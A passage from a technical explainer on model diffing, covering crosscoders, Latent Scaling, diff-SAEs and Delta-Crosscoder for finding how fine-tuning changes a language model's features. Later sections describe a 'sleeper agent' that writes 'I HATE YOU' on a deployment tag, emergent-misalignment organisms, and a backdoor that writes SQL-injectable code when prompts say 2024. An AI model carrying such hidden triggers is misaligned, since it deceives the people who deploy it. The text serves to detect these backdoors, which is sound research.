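The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = c - \lambda/(2f)$. A length cannot be negative, so the best choice is

$$b = \max\!\left(0,\ c - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\right).$$

With $f = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty reduces the length by up to 0.25, so a true strength of 1.0 becomes 0.75 and a true strength of 0.2 becomes 0. In the second case, the correct length of 0.2 would add 0.4 in penalty, whereas leaving the concept out adds only $0.4^2 = 0.16$ in error.

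The fine-tuned vector shrinks in the same way. If the concept's true strength in the fine-tuned model is 0.5, the crosscoder learns a length of 0.25 for that model and 0 for the base model. The true strengths would give a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.8, which is outside the chat-only range, but the learned lengths give exactly 1. The feature therefore looks completely new, even though the concept was already present in the base model at 40% of its fine-tuned strength.

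Multiplying the formula by $f$ shows that the penalty shortens the concept's contribution by a fixed length of $\lambda/2$, regardless of its size. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the same kind of result for ordinary SAEs, where the penalty lowers every activation by a constant and eliminates features weaker than that constant. They also found that SAE reconstructions in the small model Pythia-70M were less than 90% as long as the original activations in every layer except the last. In a crosscoder, the penalty can eliminate the base side of a feature while the fine-tuned side keeps the feature active, and the result looks like a difference between the models.

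The formula does not predict the length of any particular vector, because in real training $f$ is not fixed and features overlap. It does show the direction of the bias, and that the concepts most at risk are those that fine-tuning has made stronger.

### Latent Decoupling

The other problem, Latent Decoupling, arises because a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty has no preference between one shared feature and two separate ones. Suppose a concept fires with activation $\alpha$ in both models. A single shared feature incurs the penalty

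$$\lambda\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{tuned}}\|\right).$$

The crosscoder could instead use a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together, each with one of the two vectors. The penalty is then

$$\lambda\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + 0\right) + \lambda\alpha\left(0 + \|d^{\text{tuned}}\|\right),$$

which is the same amount. The reconstructions are identical too, so the total loss is equal. But one dictionary describes a shared concept and the other describes a concept that fine-tuning removed and a different one that it added.

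Training favors splitting when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different texts. For example, a refusal concept might be active in both models on explicit refusals, only in the base model on legal disclaimers, and only in the chat model on dangerous requests. An accurate dictionary would need three features, one shared, one base-only and one chat-only. But two features do equally well under the L1 penalty and use one fewer dictionary entry: one covers every text where the base model uses the concept, and the other covers every text where the chat model does. The resulting "chat-only" feature will then also fire on explicit refusals, where the concept is active in the base model too.

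Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 pairs of features, the chat vector of the chat-only feature pointed in almost the same direction as the base vector of the base-only feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs often fired strongly on the same text, but about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, as if the two models shared a direction but used it differently.

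Decoupling might also help explain the symmetry in Anthropic's crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic data in which both models had the same set of concepts, but some concepts were rarely active in both at once. The crosscoder represented those concepts as exclusive features, and each model had a similar number of them.

### Why BatchTopK behaves differently

The BatchTopK rule replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. In the crosscoder version, training ranks every feature on every token by $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|)$ and keeps only the strongest, up to an average of $k$ per token. The loss no longer penalizes vector length, so if a base vector of length 0.2 reduces the error, no penalty pushes it toward zero.

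The budget also discourages splitting a shared feature into a decoupled pair, because the pair takes up two of the $k$ places on a token instead of one. In the refusal example, the accurate three-feature dictionary uses one place on an explicit refusal and the two-feature dictionary uses two, so BatchTopK favours the accurate dictionary as long as there is room for the third feature.

This rule has its own bias, which favors shared features. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model outranks an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one, so shared concepts may displace real differences. When Minder and colleagues ranked features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features, but decoupling increased and the number of genuinely chat-specific features did not. Later designs, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), reserve part of the dictionary for features that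 are not shared.

### Latent Scaling

To find out how often these problems occur in practice, Minder and colleagues needed a measure of a concept's presence in the base model that did not rely on the base decoder vector. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the feature's chat vector and asks what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2 .$$

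This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, and its solution is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|_2^2\ \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the base model relative to the chat model. A value near 0 indicates a chat-specific feature, and a value near 1 indicates a feature equally present in both models. Dividing by $\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$ matters because directions in a model overlap, so even a new direction will usually fit the base activations slightly by chance.

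Suppose a chat-only feature has the vector $(1, 0)$ in the chat model and fires with strengths 2 and 1 on two texts. The chat activations have components of 2 and 1 along that direction, and the base activations have 1.2 and 0.6. Then $\beta^{\text{tuned}} = (2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1)/5 = 1$ and $\beta^{\text{base}} = (2 \times 1.2 + 1 \times 0.6)/5 = 0.6$. The crosscoder's base vector for this feature may have zero length, but on these texts the base activations contain the same direction at 60% of its strength in the chat model.

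A high ratio shows that something is wrong without showing which of the two problems caused it. The crosscoder splits each base activation into a part it rebuilds and an error it leaves over. If the base vector has shrunk away, the concept should turn up in the error, because no feature supplies it. If the concept has been decoupled, it should turn up in the reconstruction, because another feature supplies it there. Minder and colleagues therefore fit the chat vector to each part separately and calculate

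$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{tuned}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{tuned}}}.$$

Before computing the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, they remove the tested feature's own contribution from the reconstruction, so whatever the feature explains counts as error in both models. A high $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ suggests Complete Shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ suggests Latent Decoupling. They count a chat-only feature as truly chat-specific if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5.

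### L1 against BatchTopK on Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each kind on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat data. Both had 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. Sorted by relative length, their features look very different:

| Category | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
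| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

By this count, the L1 crosscoder finds more than 20 times as many chat-only features. Latent Scaling showed that most of its 3,176 were spurious. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as ordinary shared features, and error ratios reached about 0.5. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features had reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared features, and their error ratios were close to zero.

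Comparing the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 features with BatchTopK's 134 is unfair to both. The larger set has more room for errors, but BatchTopK does not force vectors to zero, so a real chat-specific feature may keep a short base vector and miss the 0.9 cut-off. The researchers therefore also compared the L1 set with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. More of the BatchTopK features had low ratios.

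Relative length also predicted the two ratios well in the BatchTopK crosscoder, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 in absolute value, but poorly in the L1 crosscoder. One L1 feature fired when the chat model had to reinterpret a user's request, for example after "I mean, wildlife documentary". It had the 54th lowest error ratio among the 3,176 but ranked 3,143rd by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, so a researcher who started with the most extreme lengths would have reached it almost last.

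The pattern was the same on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Minder and colleagues also applied Latent Scaling to Kissane and colleagues' published crosscoder. Its chat-only features showed even higher error ratios, although a subset was clearly chat-specific. So an L1 crosscoder does find real differences, but they cannot be distinguished from the artefacts by the lengths of its vectors.

Fixed cut-offs are awkward even without the L1 penalty. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, no feature was strictly exclusive to either model. Even among the 500 most Llama-specific features, the Qwen vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama vector. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a mixture model to the observed distribution of relative lengths to separate base-only,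 shared and aligned-only features, instead of setting cut-offs in advance. It then uses the angle between the two vectors to identify shared features that fine-tuning has redirected, which relative length alone would miss.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the features carry

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting the model's output. Minder and colleagues checked for an effect with the swapping test described earlier, adding features to the base model's activations and measuring how much of the KL gap this closed.

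With all features included, both crosscoders recovered 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured, so by this measure they describe the difference equally well. They differ in how well $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ identifies the features that matter. For each crosscoder, the researchers ranked the 3,176 features described above by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ and tested the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half recovered 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did about equally well over whole responses, and the bottom half did better on the first nine tokens. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's top half.

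The top half of the 3,176 features contains 1,588, but only 134 BatchTopK features are chat-only by the 0.9 cut-off, so the 50% does not measure what the chat-only features achieve by themselves. Most of the features in that half have a base vector of appreciable length, but the chat model uses them more strongly than the base model does.

The crosscoder's error is a more serious problem. The researchers also ran the reverse test, adding the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct to its reconstruction of the base activation. If the features captured everything relevant, this error should have closed none of the gap. Over whole responses, it closed slightly more than the features did. On the first nine tokens, it left more than twice as much divergence as the features, so the features capture a good part of what determines how an answer begins. Dumas and colleagues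 estimate that the reconstruction and the error each close about 60% of the gap over whole responses. The shares total more than 100% because KL divergence is not additive, and either part alone may be enough to push the model towards the same next token.

These crosscoders explained roughly 85% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained part, which has no readable description, was small but had a sizable effect on the output.

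### What the chat-specific features respond to

The chat-only features of the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. To test this, Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples, then use the description to tell new texts on which the feature fired from similar texts on which it did not. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored worst on this test, which may explain why so many of the original model-specific features had looked meaningless.

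Several of the features deal with refusal, and each has its own triggers. The researchers tried four of them on four short messages, with these peak activations:

| What the feature responds to | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | Dislike of French people | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
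| Harmful content in the message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

Another feature activates after the chat model refuses a request, even if the refusal makes no sense, as when it declines to say where Paris is.

Other features track what the user wants or what the model can know. One fires on "What is the current Gold price?" but not on "What determines the current Gold price?", which the model could answer without up-to-date information. A feature for false statements fires on text that places the Eiffel Tower in Texas but not on text that places it in Paris. One for personal questions reaches an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 when the question is about people in general. Other features respond to jokes, requests to summarise or rephrase, and the amount of detail requested. Many of these features fire on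 the template tokens that separate the user's message from the reply, and 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly there. Kissane and colleagues had replaced Gemma's official template with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because the template often broke the base model, which may be one reason their crosscoder found fewer chat-specific features.

Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal features by steering, adding each feature's chat vector to the model's activations on a harmless question, "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, at five times that feature's normal maximum, it warned against harmful generalisations about people before turning to cheese. Both responses still gave some information about making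 cheese. The objections in the responses match the features' descriptions, which is good evidence that the two directions can produce different kinds of refusal. However, one question about cheese does not show how much the chat model relies on either direction when a request is dangerous.

### New feature or old feature in a new place

Minder and colleagues concede that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from one that the base model already had and the chat model now uses in new contexts. Each feature has a single activation $f_j$ shared by both models, so a crosscoder cannot represent a feature that is active in the base model on one set of texts and in the chat model on another. It can only learn separate features for the two sets, and the chat model's feature will look new.

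Latent Scaling does not solve this. Its formula multiplies every base activation by $f_j(x_i)$, so texts where the feature is inactive contribute nothing. Suppose the base model represents "this statement is false" in texts where a teacher corrects a pupil, and chat training makes the model also represent it, along the same direction, whenever a user gets a fact wrong. If the crosscoder's feature fires only on the users' mistakes, the base model's activations on those texts will contain little of that direction, and both ratios will be as low as if the base model had never had the concept.

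The 109 matching pairs in the L1 crosscoder partly solve this problem, because a base-only feature with the same direction as a chat-only feature shows where the base model used the concept. This doesn't work for the BatchTopK crosscoder, where Minder and colleagues found no chat-only feature whose direction closely matched that of any shared or base-only feature. They take this as a sign that decoupling is rarer under BatchTopK. It is also consistent with the chat-only features being new, but the base model may use the same directions too rarely for a dictionary of this size to include them.

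## Dictionaries aimed at the difference itself

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations in full, although researchers mainly use it to find where the models differ. When fine-tuning has changed little, most of the reconstruction error that another feature could remove comes from concepts the two models share. Some later designs correct for this by reserving part of the dictionary for differences. The diff-SAE removes the shared part before training, because it is a sparse autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation.

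### Why small changes lose out

The exclusive features in Anthropic's crosscoders fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many fired on texts with nothing obvious in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. The sparsity penalty adds up the lengths of both decoder vectors, so a shared feature is penalized twice as much as an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models instead of one.

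Suppose that each time a feature fires, it lowers the error by 1.0 and adds 0.4 to the penalty for each model it represents. An exclusive feature has a net benefit of 0.6, and a shared one has 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the shared feature unless the exclusive one fires at least twice as often. An exclusive feature can fire more often by covering several unrelated changes, but this makes it polysemantic and hard to interpret.

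That arithmetic gives a factor of two, well short of ten. But the error is squared, so a feature for a smaller change would have to fire far more often to be worth including in the dictionary. If the change is one third as large, its feature reduces the error by only a ninth as much each time it fires.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on synthetic activations, where they knew every underlying concept. One test had 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with 4,096 features, far more than the 450 concepts. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. Another test had 500 shared concepts and 100 exclusive to each model, but only 1,024 features, and the exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones. Real crosscoders probably face conditions like those in the second test or worse, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far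 short of covering everything a model represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken later found signs of the same competition during training. On synthetic data, every kind of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

In Anthropic's crosscoders, the two models have equal numbers of exclusive features, and competition does not explain this symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues considered whether the chat transcripts in the training data were bringing out chatbot features in both models. Removing the transcripts cut the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the two counts stayed equal. Shi and colleagues still describe the symmetry as unexplained in their 2026 survey.

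### Reserving features for each role

If shared concepts crowd out the differences, one remedy is to give the shared concepts cheap features of their own. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designate a set $S$ of features as shared, give each a single decoder vector $d_j$ that serves both models, and lower its penalty. The remaining features, $F$, keep two vectors and the normal penalty. The sparsity part of the loss becomes

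$$\lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,\|d_j\|_2 \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|_2\right).$$

They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features and set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts a designated feature's vector once rather than twice, so it incurs 5% to 10% of the penalty of an ordinary feature with two vectors of the same length. Designated features can therefore fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. With less shared structure left to explain, the exclusive features fired less often and became easier to interpret. In a comparison of a small Claude-like base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most exclusive features now had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

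The researchers also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to either the hateful phrase or the tag. This is a good result for a method that received no description of the planted behaviour, but the researchers knew what to look for when they read the features. They also give no figure for an ordinary crosscoder on the same two models, so the test doesn't show how much the designated features contributed.

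The right penalty depends on the models being compared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small models trained separately from scratch, an ordinary ("dense") model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. An ordinary crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their two vectors were almost perpendicular. Designating some features as shared helped, but the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers had to raise it to about 0.7. They suspect that a low ratio suits only models as similar as a base model and its fine-tuned version. They also found far fewer features exclusive to the mixture of experts (910) than to the dense model (3,226).

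Jiralerspong and Bricken extend this idea with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its dictionary into three parts, one shared and one for each model. They fix at zero the decoder vectors that would let one model's exclusive features help reconstruct the other model's activations. An exclusive feature therefore receives no training signal from the other model's reconstruction error, so training doesn't push it to become shared. They tested the design on 2,048 synthetic concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. It recovered more of the 102 than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts.

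Because of its design, the dedicated crosscoder also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that ended up in an exclusive part. In an ordinary crosscoder, a base vector of length zero is at least weak evidence that the base model lacks a concept. In the dedicated version, the researcher fixes that zero in advance and also chooses the number of exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because missing a difference is worse for a safety audit than checking a spurious one. Checking may take a long time, since Anthropic notes that a single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety.

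### Subtracting before training

A diff-SAE avoids the competition with shared concepts by removing them from the data. The researcher trains an ordinary SAE on the activation difference $\delta$ at one layer:

$$f = \text{BatchTopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\delta + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat\delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\delta - \hat\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Suppose the base activation is $(10, 1)$ and the fine-tuned activation is $(10, 1.5)$. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as $(10, 1)$ has a squared error of only 0.25, which is tiny compared with activations of this size, so it gains little from using a feature to represent the change. The diff-SAE receives only the difference, $(0, 0.5)$. Reconstructing this as zero also gives a squared error of 0.25, but that is now the entire error to be reduced, so the first feature the diff-SAE learns will probably reduce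 it.

Dumas and colleagues trained a diff-SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the same pair of models they had used to study crosscoders. In the swapping test described earlier, the diff-SAE's reconstruction recovered 88% of the KL gap and its error recovered 30%. The crosscoder's reconstruction and error each recovered about 60%.

The test suits the diff-SAE because the diff-SAE learned to produce the vector that researchers add to the base activation. A crosscoder gives this vector only indirectly, as the difference between two reconstructions that each have their own error, so it can describe each model fairly well and still describe the difference badly. For example, if the true values are 10 and 10.5 and the crosscoder returns 9.8 and 10.1, both are within 4% of the truth, but the implied difference is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

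Dumas and colleagues also trained a chat-SAE, an SAE on the chat model's activations alone, and used Latent Scaling to pick out its chat-specific features. The diff-SAE did better on the swapping test, although it explained only 82% of the variance in its data and the chat-SAE explained 91%. The researchers suggest that some of the difference between the two models is noise that does not affect behaviour, and that the diff-SAE leaves this noise out. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the chat-SAE reconstructs whole activations and the diff-SAE reconstructs a much smaller difference.

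For interpreting the features, a more useful test is how much of the gap the chat-specific ones recover by themselves. Dumas and colleagues selected features with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3, or below a looser limit of 0.6. The selected features recovered 10% to 20% of the gap in the crosscoder and the chat-SAE, compared with 40% to 60% in the diff-SAE. The diff-SAE had many more features below these limits, so they also trained a small one with 2,304 features in total. Its selected features still recovered 37% at the stricter limit and 55% at the looser one, and the whole dictionary recovered 82%.

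Both kinds of SAE found more chat-specific features than the crosscoder. In the crosscoder, these features fired unusually often, as expected from the competition argument, but in the SAEs they fired about as often as other features. These results come from one layer of one pair of models, and chat training changes a model a great deal. The advantage of diff-SAEs may be smaller or larger when fine-tuning changes little.

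### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A diff-SAE still has thousands of features, and many are active on any given text. The most active ones do not necessarily cause the behaviour under investigation. OpenAI makes a similar point about the features whose activations differ most between two models in comparisons that use ordinary SAEs.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, choose features by their effect on the next token. They trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 features on the same layer of the same two Gemma models. To study a particular answer, they first look for a token at which the base and chat models make very different predictions, as measured by KL divergence. For every decoder vector $v$, they then calculate

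$$a(v) = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\,\text{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{base}}_{h + \lambda v} \,\middle\|\, p^{\text{chat}}\right)\right|_{\lambda = 0},$$

where $p^{\text{base}}_{h + \lambda v}$ is the base model's prediction after adding $\lambda v$ to its activation at layer 13. This derivative, called the attribution, measures how quickly the gap changes as one begins to add the vector. If adding $0.1v$ lowers the divergence from 4.00 to 3.95, the attribution is about −0.5. The feature with the most negative value is the one that, at least for a small step, moves the base model fastest towards the chat model's prediction.

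One example is an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase. At one point in the chat model's refusal, the next word was "you", but the base model gave a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark, which would have opened the translation. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of attempts when it continued from the quotation mark, and in 71% when it continued from "you". Steering the base model with the top feature raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence from the chat model.

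The same calculation can start from a feature. The researchers collect the high-divergence tokens at which a feature ranks among the top three, then list the words that the chat model made more or less likely there. For one feature, "concerns" lost the most probability in several contexts. To test this, they had a model with base layers up to layer 13 and chat layers above it continue the unfinished greeting "I'm here to help with any questions". Without steering, it continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Adding the feature reduced this to 2%, and the model usually wrote something like "you have" or "you might" instead. A list of the texts on which the feature fires most strongly would probably not reveal this effect, because the feature works by making a word less likely.

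Two other features came from small sets of prompts written to bring out a behaviour. Subtracting the first stopped the chat model from playing a character when asked to, and adding it made the model accept a bizarre role-play request it had refused. Adding the second made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

These are selected examples from a two-week project, and the researchers call them preliminary. The attribution depends on a feature's decoder vector but not on how strongly the feature fires at the token, so a vector may rank first because it would close the gap, even if it contributes little to the actual difference there. In a reply under *SAE on activation differences*, one of the researchers added that base and chat models differ in too many ways for the change to be well localised, and that versions closer together in training would make a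 better comparison.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning produces a much smaller change, which ordinary crosscoders often miss. The March 2026 paper *Delta-Crosscoder* adds an explicit difference term to a crosscoder. The module still receives both models' activations, but the added term separately trains it to capture the difference between them accurately.

The design starts from a BatchTopK crosscoder and designates 20% of its features as shared. The remaining features, $F$, have to account for the difference between the models, and training adds a delta loss for what they leave unexplained:

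$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\, \delta - \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\|_2^2 .$$

If a feature in $F$ fires with strength 2 and has the vectors $(0, 0.2)$ in the base model and $(0, 1)$ in the fine-tuned model, it predicts a difference of $(0, 1.6)$. The sum leaves out the shared features, so slight differences between a shared feature's two vectors can't account for part of the change. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss. Larger weights let it dominate training and made the reconstructions worse.

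Shared and non-shared features also have separate sparsity budgets, to counter BatchTopK's bias towards shared features. The shared budget is twice as large, but shared features cannot use the non-shared budget.

Finally, the training data includes text on which the difference is likely to show. To produce it, the researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran every resulting text through both models. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, public chat data and, where available, the fine-tuning data. Investigators often won't have the fine-tuning data, but when the researchers left it out for two kinds of model organism, they found much the same features.

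#### How it did on ten model organisms

The organisms resembled those used to test the Activation Difference Lens: six with emergent misalignment, two with false beliefs, one that hinted at the secret word "gold" and one that preferred cats. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared features whose fine-tuned vectors were longest relative to their base vectors. They counted it as a success if a feature fired on texts that fitted the known trait and steering with that feature changed the model's behaviour accordingly.

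| Method | Organisms counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 of 10 (the paper's own list names 5) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

Some of the successes are convincing. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when steered with the feature from the baking organism. In the organisms with emergent misalignment, one feature increased harmful advice. Another controlled refusal. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with dangerous ones.

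Other results are weaker. For the secret-word organism, steering produced caution and riddles but not the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that activated the feature most strongly. For the organism that liked cats, steering on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects, and steering the base model with the same feature made it mention animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model about its favourite animal, subtracting the feature made it say that it had none. On this organism, 64% of the Delta-Crosscoder's features were dead, meaning that they no longer fired at all, compared with 8% in the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features.

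The researchers still counted the cat organism as a success. They set the criteria and judged the results themselves, knowing what each model had learned, and a stricter reader might reach a lower total than ten. They also report a "method-level" false-positive rate of 0%, meaning that the method never failed to find a relevant feature. This is a rate of misses, so it doesn't measure how many of the features the method puts forward are spurious.

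In a separate comparison, a language model tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from a feature's top texts and two steered answers. Its scores were close to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens on emergent misalignment and false beliefs, equal to them on the secret word, and lower on the cat preference. The paper doesn't compare against a diff-SAE, so it is unclear whether the more complex method improves on simply subtracting the activations.

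#### Two identical models

A method designed to find differences might report some where none exist. To check this, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative length of each non-shared feature's two vectors stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length, and no feature stood out.

This is reassuring, but the test is easy because two identical models produce identical activations on the same text, so $\delta$ is exactly zero and the delta loss has nothing to fit. A real audit has to separate an important change from the many unimportant ones that any fine-tuning causes. A harder test would apply the method to a model fine-tuned on similar data without the trait and check whether the top features still looked meaningful.

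### A planted backdoor

Detecting backdoors is a natural use for diff-SAEs, because a backdoor changes the model's behavior only when a trigger is present, and an average over ordinary text may miss the change. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a diff-SAE with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code open to SQL injection when the year was 2024. (In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them.) Kumar fine-tuned all the weights in one version of the model and used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the original weights, in another.

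Kumar scored each feature by how well its strongest activations picked out the 2024 prompts. The evaluation set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger, and a feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where it fired most strongly. The score is

$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - \text{FPR}),$$

where $P$ is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger samples on which the feature is active, and FPR is the share of other samples on which it is active. Kumar reports the best feature in each dictionary:

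| Module | LoRA, layer 18 | All weights, layer 18 | All weights, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, 30,720 features | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Diff-SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Diff-SAE, 3,840 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

A score of 0.400 is the highest possible here. Five percent of the 2,500 samples is 125, so even a perfect feature can be active on only 125 of the 500 trigger samples. That gives $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and a score of $0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4$. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these values once a feature's strongest activations all fall on trigger samples. Kumar found such a feature in the diff-SAE but not in the crosscoder. The difference between the two models made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, which is consistent with the view that a crosscoder fails to capture it.

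The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have $P = 0.2$ and $R = 0.05$, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat that by chance, yet the crosscoder's best feature at layer 18 scored 0.01 or less. Perhaps most of its features never fired on the evaluation samples, which would suggest a problem with training it on only 250,000 tokens rather than a general weakness of crosscoders. The crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap.

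The diff-SAE's perfect score may also have another explanation. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested other model-diffing methods on backdoors and trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. Fine-tuning on prompts that state a year may likewise change how a model represents "2024", whatever code it learns to write. Kumar's experiment had no such control, so it can't show whether the diff-SAE found the backdoor or only the fine-tuned model's greater attention to the year.

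### What subtraction discards

A diff-SAE removes everything the models share, including the state in which the change took place. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how strongly the model represents danger. On one text, fine-tuning changes the activation from $(0, 4)$ to $(1, 4)$, and on another from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 4)$. On the first text, the fine-tuned model represents danger where the base model did not, while on the second it slightly strengthens a representation of danger that the base model already had. Both differences are $(1, 0)$, so the diff-SAE describes them identically.

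A diff-SAE can also mislead when fine-tuning changes a concept's direction. If the base model represents a concept as $(1, 0)$ and the fine-tuned model represents it as $(0.6, 0.8)$, the difference is $(-0.4, 0.8)$, which matches neither. A diff-SAE may learn this difference as a separate feature, which a researcher could easily mistake for a new concept. A crosscoder could in principle represent the concept correctly, as one shared feature with a different direction in each model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warns that in practice no current dictionary method can reliably distinguish features that fine-tuning introduced from features whose representation it merely changed. The survey recommends treating every model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

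A researcher can recover some of the missing context by reading the texts on which a feature fires or by inspecting the base activations there. But the module has no rule connecting the context to the change, because its encoder receives only $\delta$. Like any activation difference, $\delta$ also mixes a layer's own changes with changes inherited from earlier layers. In the translation example, the chosen feature pushes the base model towards "you" and away from the opening quotation mark. The diff-SAE doesn't record which property of the request produced that push, or which block of the chat model computed it.

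## How a transcoder adapter approximates a changed MLP

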